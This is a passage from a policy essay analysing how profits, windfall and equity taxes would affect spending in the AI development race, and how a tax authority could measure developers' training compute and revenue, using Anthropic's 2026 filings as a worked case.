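More competition would reduce the need for one. If three equal developers shared the market in the example and each decided how much to supply, the missing sales would cost society about $11bn instead of $45bn. Their combined profit would also be smaller, at $67.5bn, so they would have less to compete for.

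## Taxes on profits, windfalls and company shares

Unlike a revenue tax, a profits tax gives a seller with few rivals no reason to raise its price. But it does nothing to slow the AI race if developers can deduct every cost and get refunds for their losses. American law now lets them deduct nearly every cost immediately.

### The tax on a new data centre

A July 2025 law made expensing permanent, so companies can deduct the full cost of an investment in the year they make it. The law covers most equipment, including chips and servers, and research done in the United States. Companies still have to spread the cost of most buildings over 39 years and the cost of foreign research over 15.

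Suppose a developer spends $9bn on equipment for a data centre and $1bn on the building. It can deduct the equipment immediately, which saves it $1.9bn of tax at the federal rate of 21%. The deductions for the building are spread over so many years that their present value is only $0.3bn, at a discount rate of 8% a year. The developer can therefore deduct about 93% of the total cost in present value, and in the three-developer contest such a tax would reduce each developer's spending only from $20bn to $19.6bn.

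Borrowing can turn this small tax into a subsidy. Take a $100 server that brings in $106 a year later and is then worthless. After the deduction it costs the company $79, and after tax it brings in $83.74, so the company earns 6%, as it would without any tax. If the company borrows the $79 at 6%, the $83.74 exactly repays the loan, and deducting the interest saves the company about another dollar in tax. The company would therefore break even on a server that brought in only $104.74, even though the money could have earned more elsewhere. American law limits interest deductions to 30% of a measure of earnings, so the subsidy is most useful to companies that already make large profits.

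Federal corporate tax receipts fell from about $530bn in fiscal 2024 to about $452bn in fiscal 2025, during the AI boom. AI investment explains only part of the fall, because the new deductions apply to every industry and companies could also deduct research costs left over from 2022 to 2024. Much of the missing revenue is only delayed. A company that buys $100bn of servers deducts all of it in the first year instead of $20bn, which cuts that year's tax by $16.8bn but leaves nothing to deduct for those servers in later years. But as long as the company's purchases keep growing, new deductions keep its tax bill low.

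### Would ending the tax breaks be enough?

Removing these deductions would require no new tax, but it would reduce spending very little. Without expensing, a company would deduct the cost of servers over about six tax years, and the deductions would still be worth 88 cents per dollar of cost. Research deductions would be worth 83 cents under the rule that applied to domestic research from 2022 to 2024. If each developer divides its spending equally between equipment and research, ending expensing for both would reduce each developer's spending from $20bn to about $19.2bn.

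The federal research credit matters about as much. It is worth roughly six cents per additional dollar of qualifying research, after allowing for the reduction in later years' credits that extra research now causes. Ending both the credit and expensing would cut spending by about 8%, compared with the one-third cut needed under the BIS baseline. The credit is also the wrong one of the two to remove first if research has the large spillovers that Bloom and colleagues found.

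State tax breaks can be worth more than federal ones. Ending federal expensing would raise the after-tax cost of a server by 3.3%, while ending Virginia's sales tax exemption would raise it by 5.3%.

A general repeal of expensing would also raise taxes on farms and factories that are not part of the AI race. The best tax break to remove is the deduction for interest on equipment that a company has already expensed, because it subsidises investments that would otherwise lose money. This reason applies even if AI developers do not overspend.

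### The windfall clause

Other proposals apply only to very large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests that AI companies promise now to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them, for the benefit of people around the world. The amount would depend on a company's annual profit as a share of world output, which is now roughly $120tn.

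| Annual profit, share of world output | In today's money | Given away from each extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120bn | Nothing |
| 0.1–1% | $120bn–1.2tn | 1 cent |
| 1–10% | $1.2tn–12tn | 20 cents |
| Above 10% | Above $12tn | 50 cents |

In their example, a company earns $5tn in 2060, when world output is $268tn, and gives away $488bn, slightly less than 10% of its profit. If developers expected every win to be that large, the clause would reduce each developer's spending in the contest from $20bn to about $18bn. Developers with smaller wins would owe little or nothing, so the actual effect would be weaker.

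The promise is easy to make because its expected cost is low. O'Keefe and colleagues assume a 1% chance of such profits and estimate the cost to a company in 2019 at $649m, although discounting the payments at their stated rate of 10% gives closer to $1bn. They argue that American courts would judge the promise by its expected cost when the company made it, as they do with share options, and so would probably allow it.

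The clause applies to each year's profit separately. Research that a company paid for long before its breakthrough would not reduce what it owed, so for early research the clause works like a small revenue tax. Once the company is in a high bracket, it can deduct new research from the profits covered by the clause. The clause then offsets the same share of the research's cost as it takes of the return, as an ordinary profits tax does.

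O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall, but they see advantages in the clause because it needs only the companies' consent and can share money across borders. They suggest reducing the donation if taxes were also high.

### When companies would sign

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, ask whether companies would agree to such a clause. In their model, each company has a fixed ability and chooses a level of safety, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. More safety slows a company down, and the company with the highest ability minus safety wins. If there is a disaster, every company gets nothing.

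The winner's choice of safety depends on its lead, Δ, and on how much companies mind losing to a rival, which Bova and colleagues call enmity, e. When e is zero, a company is as happy for its rival to win as to win itself. When e is one, it minds a rival's win as much as a disaster. If companies know one another's abilities, the winner's safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of one.

Under the clause, the winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize. Companies may value what the donations achieve, so let d measure how much they mind the money going there, on the same scale as e. The clause multiplies enmity by

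(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the chance of avoiding disaster is 40%. If companies pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well (d = 0.2), that chance rises to 72%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, because the extra safety is worth more to it than the money it gives away. Pledging 65% would remove the danger altogether.

Companies gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous, and they often still want the clause after learning who is ahead. But Bova and colleagues assume the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one refusal would stop it. They also assume companies trust the winner to pay, which may be optimistic if the winner becomes powerful enough to ignore a court.

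A tax could avoid the need for unanimous consent, but in this model its effect depends on how the government spends the money. If companies see no value in that spending, d is one and enmity does not change. The tax then shrinks the winner's payoff and the losers' payoffs by the same fraction, much like Gan's tax on everything a developer has at stake. The model also leaves out companies' own spending, since they choose only how careful to be.

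### How a windfall tax can speed up the race

A compulsory windfall tax can even make developers spend more, depending on what they may deduct. Suppose one of the three developers wins the whole $90bn, and each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. The other two lose what they spent and get no refund. Without a tax, each still spends $20bn. The table shows an original calculation, in billions of dollars.

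| | Spending, each | Tax paid by the winner | Expected profit after tax, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 50% of all profit | 13.8 | 38.1 | 3.5 |
| 50% of profit above $50bn | 21.5 | 9.2 | 5.4 |
| 50% of revenue above $50bn | 15.6 | 20 | 7.8 |

The tax on all profit slows the race because it applies to the whole prize, while only the winner can use its deductions. With a threshold of $50bn, much of the prize is untaxed, but the winner still deducts its spending at the full 50%. Before deductions, the tax takes $20bn, or 22% of the prize. The deductions reduce the cost of a developer's last dollar of spending by 28 cents. Of this, 17 cents come from its one-in-three chance of winning and saving 50 cents of tax. The other 11 cents come from the extra spending making the developer more likely to win and use its earlier deductions. Spending rises because its cost falls by 28%,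 while the reward falls by only 22%.

With three developers, a profits tax slows the race if its threshold is below $40bn and speeds it up if the threshold is higher, whatever the tax rate. A higher rate strengthens either effect, so a 75% tax on profit above $50bn would raise spending to $22.9bn. With only two developers, the effect reverses at a threshold of $22.5bn.

Taxing revenue above $50bn removes the problem because companies can't deduct their costs from it. A government that preferred to tax profit could get the same result by not letting companies deduct what they spend on the race when it calculates the windfall.

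### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the government to take shares in AI companies instead of money. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the Senate in June 2026, would make each large AI company issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned half the company. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that an annual dividend of 5% from the fund would pay every American more than $1,000.

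The tax would apply to companies with over $200m a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, the chips and computers in them, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It would therefore cover Nvidia and the large cloud companies as well as AI developers.

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* describes a one-time transfer, but the bill also contains a continuing tax. Whenever a company later issued shares, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. This tax has a much larger effect on the race than the one-time transfer.

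Suppose a company that the Treasury already half owns can spend $10bn on a project that returns $15bn. If it uses its own cash, its private owners bear half the cost and receive half the return, so they gain $2.5bn. If it sells new shares to raise the money, private investors provide the whole $10bn. The Treasury receives matching shares for free and still takes half the return, so private owners as a group lose $2.5bn. They would break even only if the project returned $20bn.

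The next table applies this to the original contest, in which the three developers share the prize.

| How the developer pays | Private owners' part of the cost | Private owners' part of the prize | Spending, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash or loans, after the transfer | Half | Half | $20bn |
| New shares, after the transfer | All | Half | $10bn |
| Cash or new shares, before a transfer that owners expect | All | Half | $10bn |

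The bill would therefore do most to slow start-ups that were still below the $200m limit or that depended on new shareholders. A company with plenty of cash could carry on as before. Others would have a reason to borrow, which would add to the danger of the debt-driven bust modelled by the BIS. Companies would also pay researchers less in shares, because a $1m award of new shares would cost the existing private owners $1m, while $1m in cash would cost them half as much and the Treasury would bear the rest.

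Sanders told the Associated Press (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*, 2026) that the public would lose no money even in a bust. The fund would pay nothing for its shares, but their value would fall with everyone else's. A cash-rich company's incentives stay unchanged because the Treasury bears half of any loss.

Another part of the bill might slow the race more. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, a company with other businesses would have to separate its AI business within 90 days, and the separated businesses could not lend to each other or share directors. Google could then no longer use advertising money to train models or deduct its AI losses from its advertising profits.

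The fund would also elect directors, who could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit. Sanders's office presents this as a way for Americans to "slow it down". An owner of half of every developer would normally have a strong reason to stop them from spending heavily to take customers from one another. But the bill forbids the fund to use its votes in a way that coordinates competitors' conduct. Its directors could press each company to be careful, but they probably could not arrange a slower pace for all of them.

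Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that a government cannot regulate companies neutrally when it owns part of them. The fund's dividend would be about $350bn a year, so Congress might hesitate to do anything that lowered AI profits, much as Virginia may now want more data centres.

### A smaller public stake

The idea of a tax paid in shares comes from the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*. They want the tax to compensate people whose work trained the models, help displaced workers, and give the public a voice inside AI companies. They expect companies to challenge it in court as an unconstitutional seizure of property. A 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells is a precedent in favour of the tax.

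Bearer-Friend and Polcz write in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that Sanders has put their idea into practice. Their own version is milder. They leave the tax rate to the political process but do not want the government to control the companies, and they propose no further tax when a company issues more shares.

That omission matters for the race because, after the transfer, new investors would buy shares at a fair price and dilute the Treasury's stake along with everyone else's. The tax would then not affect how much companies spend from cash or from money raised by selling new shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz nevertheless expect dilution to reduce investment in AI. That is plausible for companies that have not yet handed over shares, and for investors who doubt that the government will take shares only once. A start-up that expected to give up 10% of its shares would spend about $18bn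 in the contest instead of $20bn.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider three ways a company could pay in shares. It could issue the same kinds of shares it already has, create a new kind with rights set by law, or put its AI business into a separate company and hand over part of that company. The third option would keep the public from owning unrelated businesses, but they warn that it gives companies more opportunity to manipulate the shares' value.

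A government stake could also subsidise the race. Suppose the government owns 20% of a developer's AI subsidiary. The subsidiary pays for all the research, but half of the reward goes to the parent company's advertising business. The parent then bears 80% of the cost and receives 90% of the reward. If its rivals are in the same position, it spends $22.5bn instead of $20bn. Sanders's separation rule would prevent this by cutting the tie between the two businesses.

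President Trump and Sam Altman have discussed a voluntary public stake instead. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect it to be negotiated privately and to consist of non-voting shares or a portion of revenue. These would affect the race differently, because non-voting shares would take part of the profit left after costs, while a portion of revenue would work like a revenue tax for as long as the agreement lasted.

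### A profits tax in a race to automate

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, compare taxes in a different race, among companies that use AI to replace their workers. Each company saves s on every task it automates. But the workers it dismisses spend less, and this costs the companies in its market ℓ in lost sales, spread equally among all N of them. If k measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate, each company automates the fraction

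(s − ℓ/N)/k

of its tasks, although the companies' combined profit would be highest at

(s − ℓ)/k.

In one of their illustrations, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income in the market, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of lost wages. This makes s 70% of the wage and ℓ 35%. With three companies and k equal to the wage, each company automates 58% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for all of them.

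A proportional tax on profits leaves automation at 58%, because it reduces the savings and the lost sales by the same fraction. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task, here 23% of a wage, lowers it to 35%. If shared ownership gave workers half of all profits and they spent the money like wages, they would buy more from these companies and automation would fall slightly, to 56%. Dividends from a public fund might have a similarly small effect if the fund owned shares in the automating companies.

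The result on profits taxes carries over to AI developers only if they can deduct every cost and get refunds for their losses. The harm also differs, because a developer that buys more chips doesn't reduce its rivals' sales by putting their customers out of work. An extension of the model comes closer, because it lets AI raise output as well as cut costs. Each company then has a further reason to automate, which is to take sales from the others. These gains cancel out when all of them do it, so the corrective tax has to be higher. But that tax maximises the companies' combined profit, which, like the surplus in the BIS report, leaves out what customers gain.

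A tax on automation would still affect developers indirectly, because their customers would buy less AI. If automation fell from 58% of tasks to 35%, the prize shrank in proportion and the price of AI stayed the same, each developer would spend $12bn on the race instead of $20bn. Developers would probably cut their prices to keep some of those customers, so automation would fall by less than intended.

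## Measuring training spending and revenue

The calculations so far treat a developer's spending and revenue as known. A tax authority would have to measure both, and the results would depend heavily on what it counted, especially as training spending.

### Thresholds in existing laws

Some AI safety laws already single out developers by how much computing they use in training or how much they sell. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, a 2023 US executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump later revoked the order. The EU total includes all computing meant to improve a model before its release, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and generating artificial training data. Developers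 count the operations themselves and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that they will.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes to a model. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500m in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, used a cost test instead, covering developers that had spent more than $100m on compute to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to switch to California's revenue test.

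These thresholds are low by current standards. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so at a rent of $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14m and 10²⁶ about $140m. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10bn a quarter. Even a large counting error would rarely change which of these rules apply to a company of that size, but under a tax, a 10% error in the count changes the bill by 10%.

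The laws also count operations model by model. A small experiment that a developer abandons does not add to any model's total, although the developer paid for it and may have learned from it.

### What Anthropic's accounts separate

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 to prepare for selling shares to the public. The table shows its compute costs for the first half of the year, based on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Tom's Hardware estimated the figures in the second and third rows.

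| Use of compute, January–June 2026 | Cost |
|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38bn |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64bn |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93bn |
| Total | $8.95bn |

Two-thirds of the compute therefore went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, but the accounts do not break this amount down. The $5.93bn includes the runs that produced released models, the experiments that preceded them, failed runs and the use of Claude to write code for Anthropic's engineers.

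Salaries are harder to find. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*, a newsletter's analysis of the filing, calculates that moving half of Anthropic's research and development costs into the cost of serving customers would lower its gross margin from 85% to about 55.5%. That drop implies research and development costs of about $9.7bn for the half-year. At least $5.93bn of this was compute, which leaves at most $3.8bn for researchers' pay, data and everything else. A tax on research compute would therefore miss up to two-fifths of Anthropic's research spending.

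Employees receive part of their pay in shares, and the cost of those shares can change with the company's valuation. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic also recorded $2.0bn of non-cash charges in the third quarter for matching donations. A tax on research salaries would need a rule for such items.

Compute is the largest cost at smaller developers too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, estimates that compute made up 57–70% of total spending in 2025 at Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, according to the blog Awesome Capital (2026). At Z.ai, compute for research and training alone was 58%.

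OpenAI has put off its own share sale until 2027, and less is known about its costs. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports third-quarter revenue of $10bn and an operating loss of $10.9bn. Its operating costs were therefore about $20.9bn, but these figures do not show how much of that went to training.

Cost estimates for single training runs cover even less. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of frontier training runs has grown about 2.4 times every year since 2016. At that pace, a frontier run that costs $100m today would cost about $1.4bn in three years, so any fixed dollar threshold would soon apply to developers well behind the leaders.

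### The price of an hour of compute

Even if everyone agreed on which computers did the training, they could still dispute its cost. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost among them.

The method of measurement matters because the price of the same amount of compute can vary widely. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0bn on compute under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Its total spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter was $9.86bn, according to the research company Sacra.

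Suppose short-term compute costs twice as much per hour and research takes two-thirds of the hours, close to its share in the first half. Research then costs $5.0bn if Anthropic assigns it the cheapest hours, $7.4bn if it assigns the most expensive, and $6.6bn at an average price. A 50% tax would collect between $2.5bn and $3.7bn for the same work. Anthropic could reasonably argue for the lowest figure, since it buys short-term compute when customers' demand exceeds its existing capacity.

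Developers that own their chips must also choose how many years to spread the cost over. Kshirsagar and Chen report that large technology companies write off computing equipment over five or six years, but they estimate that AI chips last only one to three. Spreading the cost of $12bn of chips over six years gives $2bn a year, while spreading it over three gives $4bn. Their low estimate relies partly on an anonymous Google engineer and partly on how quickly better chips appear. However, Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe rising rental prices even for Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H100. This suggests that old chips keep earning money while compute is scarce.

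A tax would also need a rule about timing. Anthropic has signed contracts and leases worth about $895bn, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, but only $69.8bn is due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Anthropic records the expense when the compute becomes available. Many of the contracts require payment "regardless of actual usage", according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so some of the cost may be for chips that do neither training nor inference.

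### Where training ends and inference begins

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of an AI system into two main phases, development and deployment, which roughly match training and inference. The paper presents this as a simplification, and it has become less accurate since.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, shows why. Suppose a developer has its model try each of 10,000 programming problems 100 times, producing a million answers by the same process it uses to answer customers. A program tests the answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the successful ones more likely. If producing the answers costs $80m and adjusting the model costs $20m, a tax on "training" could apply to $20m or to $100m. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning but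 does not specify whether this includes producing the answers.

Models also write material for training other models. The EU's rule covers artificial data that a developer generates to improve a model, but a developer may also reuse text that its model first wrote for another purpose. Customers can also train on a model's output, as when a rival buys it for distillation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* notes that such purchases can bring in revenue for Anthropic, although the company tries to limit them. In that case, Anthropic produces the text through inference and the rival uses it for training.

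AI agents that do research are the hardest case. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. When an agent writes code for the next training run, its work is technically inference because it runs a finished model, but economically it replaces some of a researcher's work.

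OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If 1,000 researchers each used that much for 230 days a year, they would use about $550m of AI a year. But running its own model costs a developer much less than the list price. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, the $550m of use would cost the developer about $80m. A tax on training spending would therefore need rules for whether to count this use and how to value it.

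Exempting safety research would also require deciding which computing counts as safety work. Anthropic reported that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in a sample week in July. When computing helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so the figure is conservative. A tax exemption would give developers a reason to count that computing as safety work instead.

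### Gross and net revenue

Companies disagree about how much of a customer's bill to record as revenue, even though having a paid bill makes revenue seem easier to measure. Businesses can buy Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts. The cloud company charges the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

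When Anthropic sells through a cloud company, it records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as a sales cost. For some sales of this kind, OpenAI records only its own share as revenue. American accounting rules permit both methods, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The choice usually depends on whether the developer or the cloud company is the main provider of the service.

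Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3bn, and it paid cloud companies and other partners at least $2.7bn in fees. Deducting those fees would reduce its revenue to at most $13.6bn. A 3% tax, the starting rate in Casar's bill, would then collect at most $408m instead of $489m. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17bn was 70% higher than OpenAI's, but it would be only about 40% higher after deducting the same proportion for partner fees.

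A tax on gross revenue could also tax the fee Anthropic pays the cloud company twice, once as part of Anthropic's revenue and once as part of the cloud company's. Legislators could prevent this by letting a developer deduct any fee it pays to a company that is also subject to the tax.

OpenAI has shown advertisements in ChatGPT since February 2026, and by August they were on course to bring in $1bn a year. A revenue tax would apply to this income if the law taxed everything an AI product earns, but not if it taxed only token sales.

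### When suppliers are also investors

Amazon has invested about $18bn in Anthropic and Google about $23bn, and both have promised more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Anthropic has committed to buy at least $110bn of compute from Amazon and about $121bn from Google. Critics call these arrangements circular because some of the money goes back to the company that invested it.

If Google invests $10bn in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Google's cloud, the money still pays for chips that run training jobs, so a compute tax should count all $10bn. Google also gains $10bn of cloud revenue that it funded itself. A tax on cloud revenue would include that money, but a tax on AI developers' revenue would not, because none of it comes from Anthropic's sales.

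The larger problem for a compute tax is that a supplier and a developer can agree on the price of compute and the price of the developer's shares together. Suppose a cloud company provides compute worth $10bn, charges $6bn for it and receives $4bn of extra shares in the developer. A 50% tax on the invoiced price then collects $3bn instead of $5bn, because the part paid in shares is not taxed.

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have valued training at the average market price of cloud compute when training began, regardless of what the developer paid. A tax could use the same method to prevent developers from reducing their measured spending by paying below-market prices. However, someone would have to choose the market price, and prices differ greatly between short-term and long-term contracts. The bill also left the assessment to the developer.

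Borrowing makes the true cost of compute harder to measure. In some deals, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees the debt. That guarantee is valuable to Anthropic, but it need not appear on a compute invoice. Separately from its compute costs, Anthropic recorded a loss of about $10.4bn in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from its financing deals with partners. If Anthropic accepted some of those deals' terms to get chips, its compute bill understates what it paid for them.

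Suppliers can also lend to their customers. Kshirsagar and Chen write that telecoms equipment makers did this in the late 1990s, and some of their apparent sales turned into bad debts when the customers failed. A revenue tax would need to refund the tax on sales that customers never paid for.

Investors' gains are another part of the reward that a revenue tax would miss. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5bn in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The increase was several times Anthropic's revenue for the quarter, but it involved no sales by Amazon.

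### AI inside a larger company

Measuring compute at Google and Meta raises problems similar to those of measuring their revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The range is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI's estimate for Meta is uncertain for the same reason.

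At about $8,500 per chip per year, the figure used earlier for Virginia's tax, DeepMind's compute would cost between $8.5bn and $21bn a year. A tax authority could narrow that range by demanding Google's internal records. But those records would contain prices that one part of Google charges another, and Google could set those prices to reduce its tax. Tax authorities already face this problem when multinational companies trade with their own subsidiaries, and often look for a comparable sale between unrelated companies. Such sales exist here because Google rents its AI chips to other companies.

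### One developer's accounts under different definitions

The table lists a hypothetical developer's costs for one year, in billions of dollars, to show how much these choices can matter. The first measure of training spending includes only the compute for final training runs, and the second includes all research spending.

| | Cost | Final runs only | All research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs, including reinforcement learning | 2 | 2 | 2 |
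| Experiments and failed runs | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Generating training data | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AI agents used by researchers | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Research salaries | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Serving paying customers | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Serving free users | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 2 | 11 |

Customers pay $20bn for the developer's services. Half of this comes through cloud companies, which keep $3bn, so the developer's revenue is $20bn gross or $17bn net.

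The next table applies the tax rates that the BIS baseline implied in the simple contest. It shows the tax bills before the developer responds to the tax.

| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| 50% tax on training spending | $1bn | $5.5bn |
| 33⅓% tax on revenue | $5.7bn | $6.7bn |

The spending tax is five and a half times as high when it covers all research instead of final runs alone, while the revenue tax is only 18% higher under the gross definition than under the net one. The choice of definition also changes the effect on the race more for the spending tax. If the developer always uses its research inputs in fixed proportions, a tax on final runs alone raises the cost of research by 9%, and the contest formula implies that the developer does 8% less research. A tax on all research cuts research by a third. The revenue tax cuts it by a third under the net definition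 and by 39% under the gross one, because the developer then also pays tax on the $3bn that the cloud companies keep.

A higher rate could not fully make up for the narrow definition. Collecting $5.5bn from final runs would take a rate of 275%, and at that rate the developer would try hard to understate its spending on them. It could, for example, train a model most of the way in an "experiment" and describe only the last few weeks as the final run. SB 53 guards against part of this by counting later changes to a model together with its original training.

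Revenue is a less reliable tax base if the developer belongs to a larger company. Suppose a sister company sells $15bn of office software with the AI assistant built in, and can plausibly attribute anything from a sixth to half of the price to AI. Taxable revenue then ranges from $19.5bn to $27.5bn, and the tax from $6.5bn to $9.2bn. This range is still much narrower than the one for training spending, but a company that earned nearly all its AI income this way could cut its tax by two-thirds by attributing a sixth of the price to AI instead of half.

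### What a tax authority could audit

Cloud invoices are a good starting point because both the buyer and the seller record them. Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the rocket company SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic would pay it $1.25bn a month for compute in Memphis. Anthropic's later filing describes payments of about $3.1bn a month to SpaceXAI, a rival AI developer owned by SpaceX, once all the capacity is ready. An auditor could compare such figures and ask about any difference.

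There is plenty of material for these checks. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* counted 999 filings naming Anthropic that were added to the US securities regulator's database between 1 January and 17 July 2026, before Anthropic itself had made any public filings there.

However, one supplier's bills are not enough to measure a developer's total compute spending. The writer Ed Zitron obtained figures showing that Anthropic spent $2.66bn on Amazon's cloud in the first nine months of 2025, according to OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services*. Anthropic's accounts later showed total compute and infrastructure costs of $4.38bn for those months, so Amazon's bills made up about 61% of the total.

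Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute spending fairly well without seeing its invoices. Epoch AI put Anthropic's compute spending for 2025 at $6.8bn, and the company later reported $7.3bn. An error of 7% is too large for calculating a tax bill, but an estimate this accurate would be enough to detect a company hiding half of its compute.

Chip records offer a separate check. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, and they discuss an international register of AI chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* describes an open database of chip sales that could help to test such a register. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that developers rent much of the compute they use, so a register of chip owners would not identify the developers. The tax authority would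 also have to match each chip to the cloud company's rental contracts.

Electricity meters can show whether a company has reported all its data centres. A million H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling, use about 12bn kilowatt-hours a year when they run constantly. That much electricity is hard to hide, and utilities already bill for it. But newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so an auditor would also need to know which chips are in the building to estimate how much computing they do. The auditor also could not distinguish training from inference using meter readings. Customers use AI more during working hours, but a developer can keep electricity use steady by running reinforcement learning when demand is lower.

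Invoices, chip records and meters together could therefore establish a developer's total compute with some confidence. Splitting that total by purpose would require internal records of which team ran each job and why. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a developer allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures. An auditor with similar access could examine a sample of jobs, for example to see whether the output of jobs recorded as customer work later appeared in training data.

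A simpler method would be to measure the compute that serves paying customers and treat the rest as training and research. Customers' bills show how many tokens they bought, and an auditor could run the same model to estimate what those tokens cost to produce. For Anthropic's first half of 2026, subtracting the $2.38bn spent on serving paying customers from total compute spending of $8.95bn gives $6.57bn. That is at most 11% above the $5.93bn that Tom's Hardware estimates for training, research and internal use. The difference is free access to Claude, which would be taxed as research under this method.

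A developer would then save tax by exaggerating the cost of serving customers. If its shares trade publicly and the tax uses its published accounts, it has some reason not to, because recording research compute as a cost of serving customers would also lower the gross margin that investors look at. A private company has less to lose from a low margin.

The method would work poorly for Google, which uses AI to answer many search queries that no customer pays for directly. The tax authority would have to decide whether to treat those answers as a service funded by advertising or as free use to be taxed as research.
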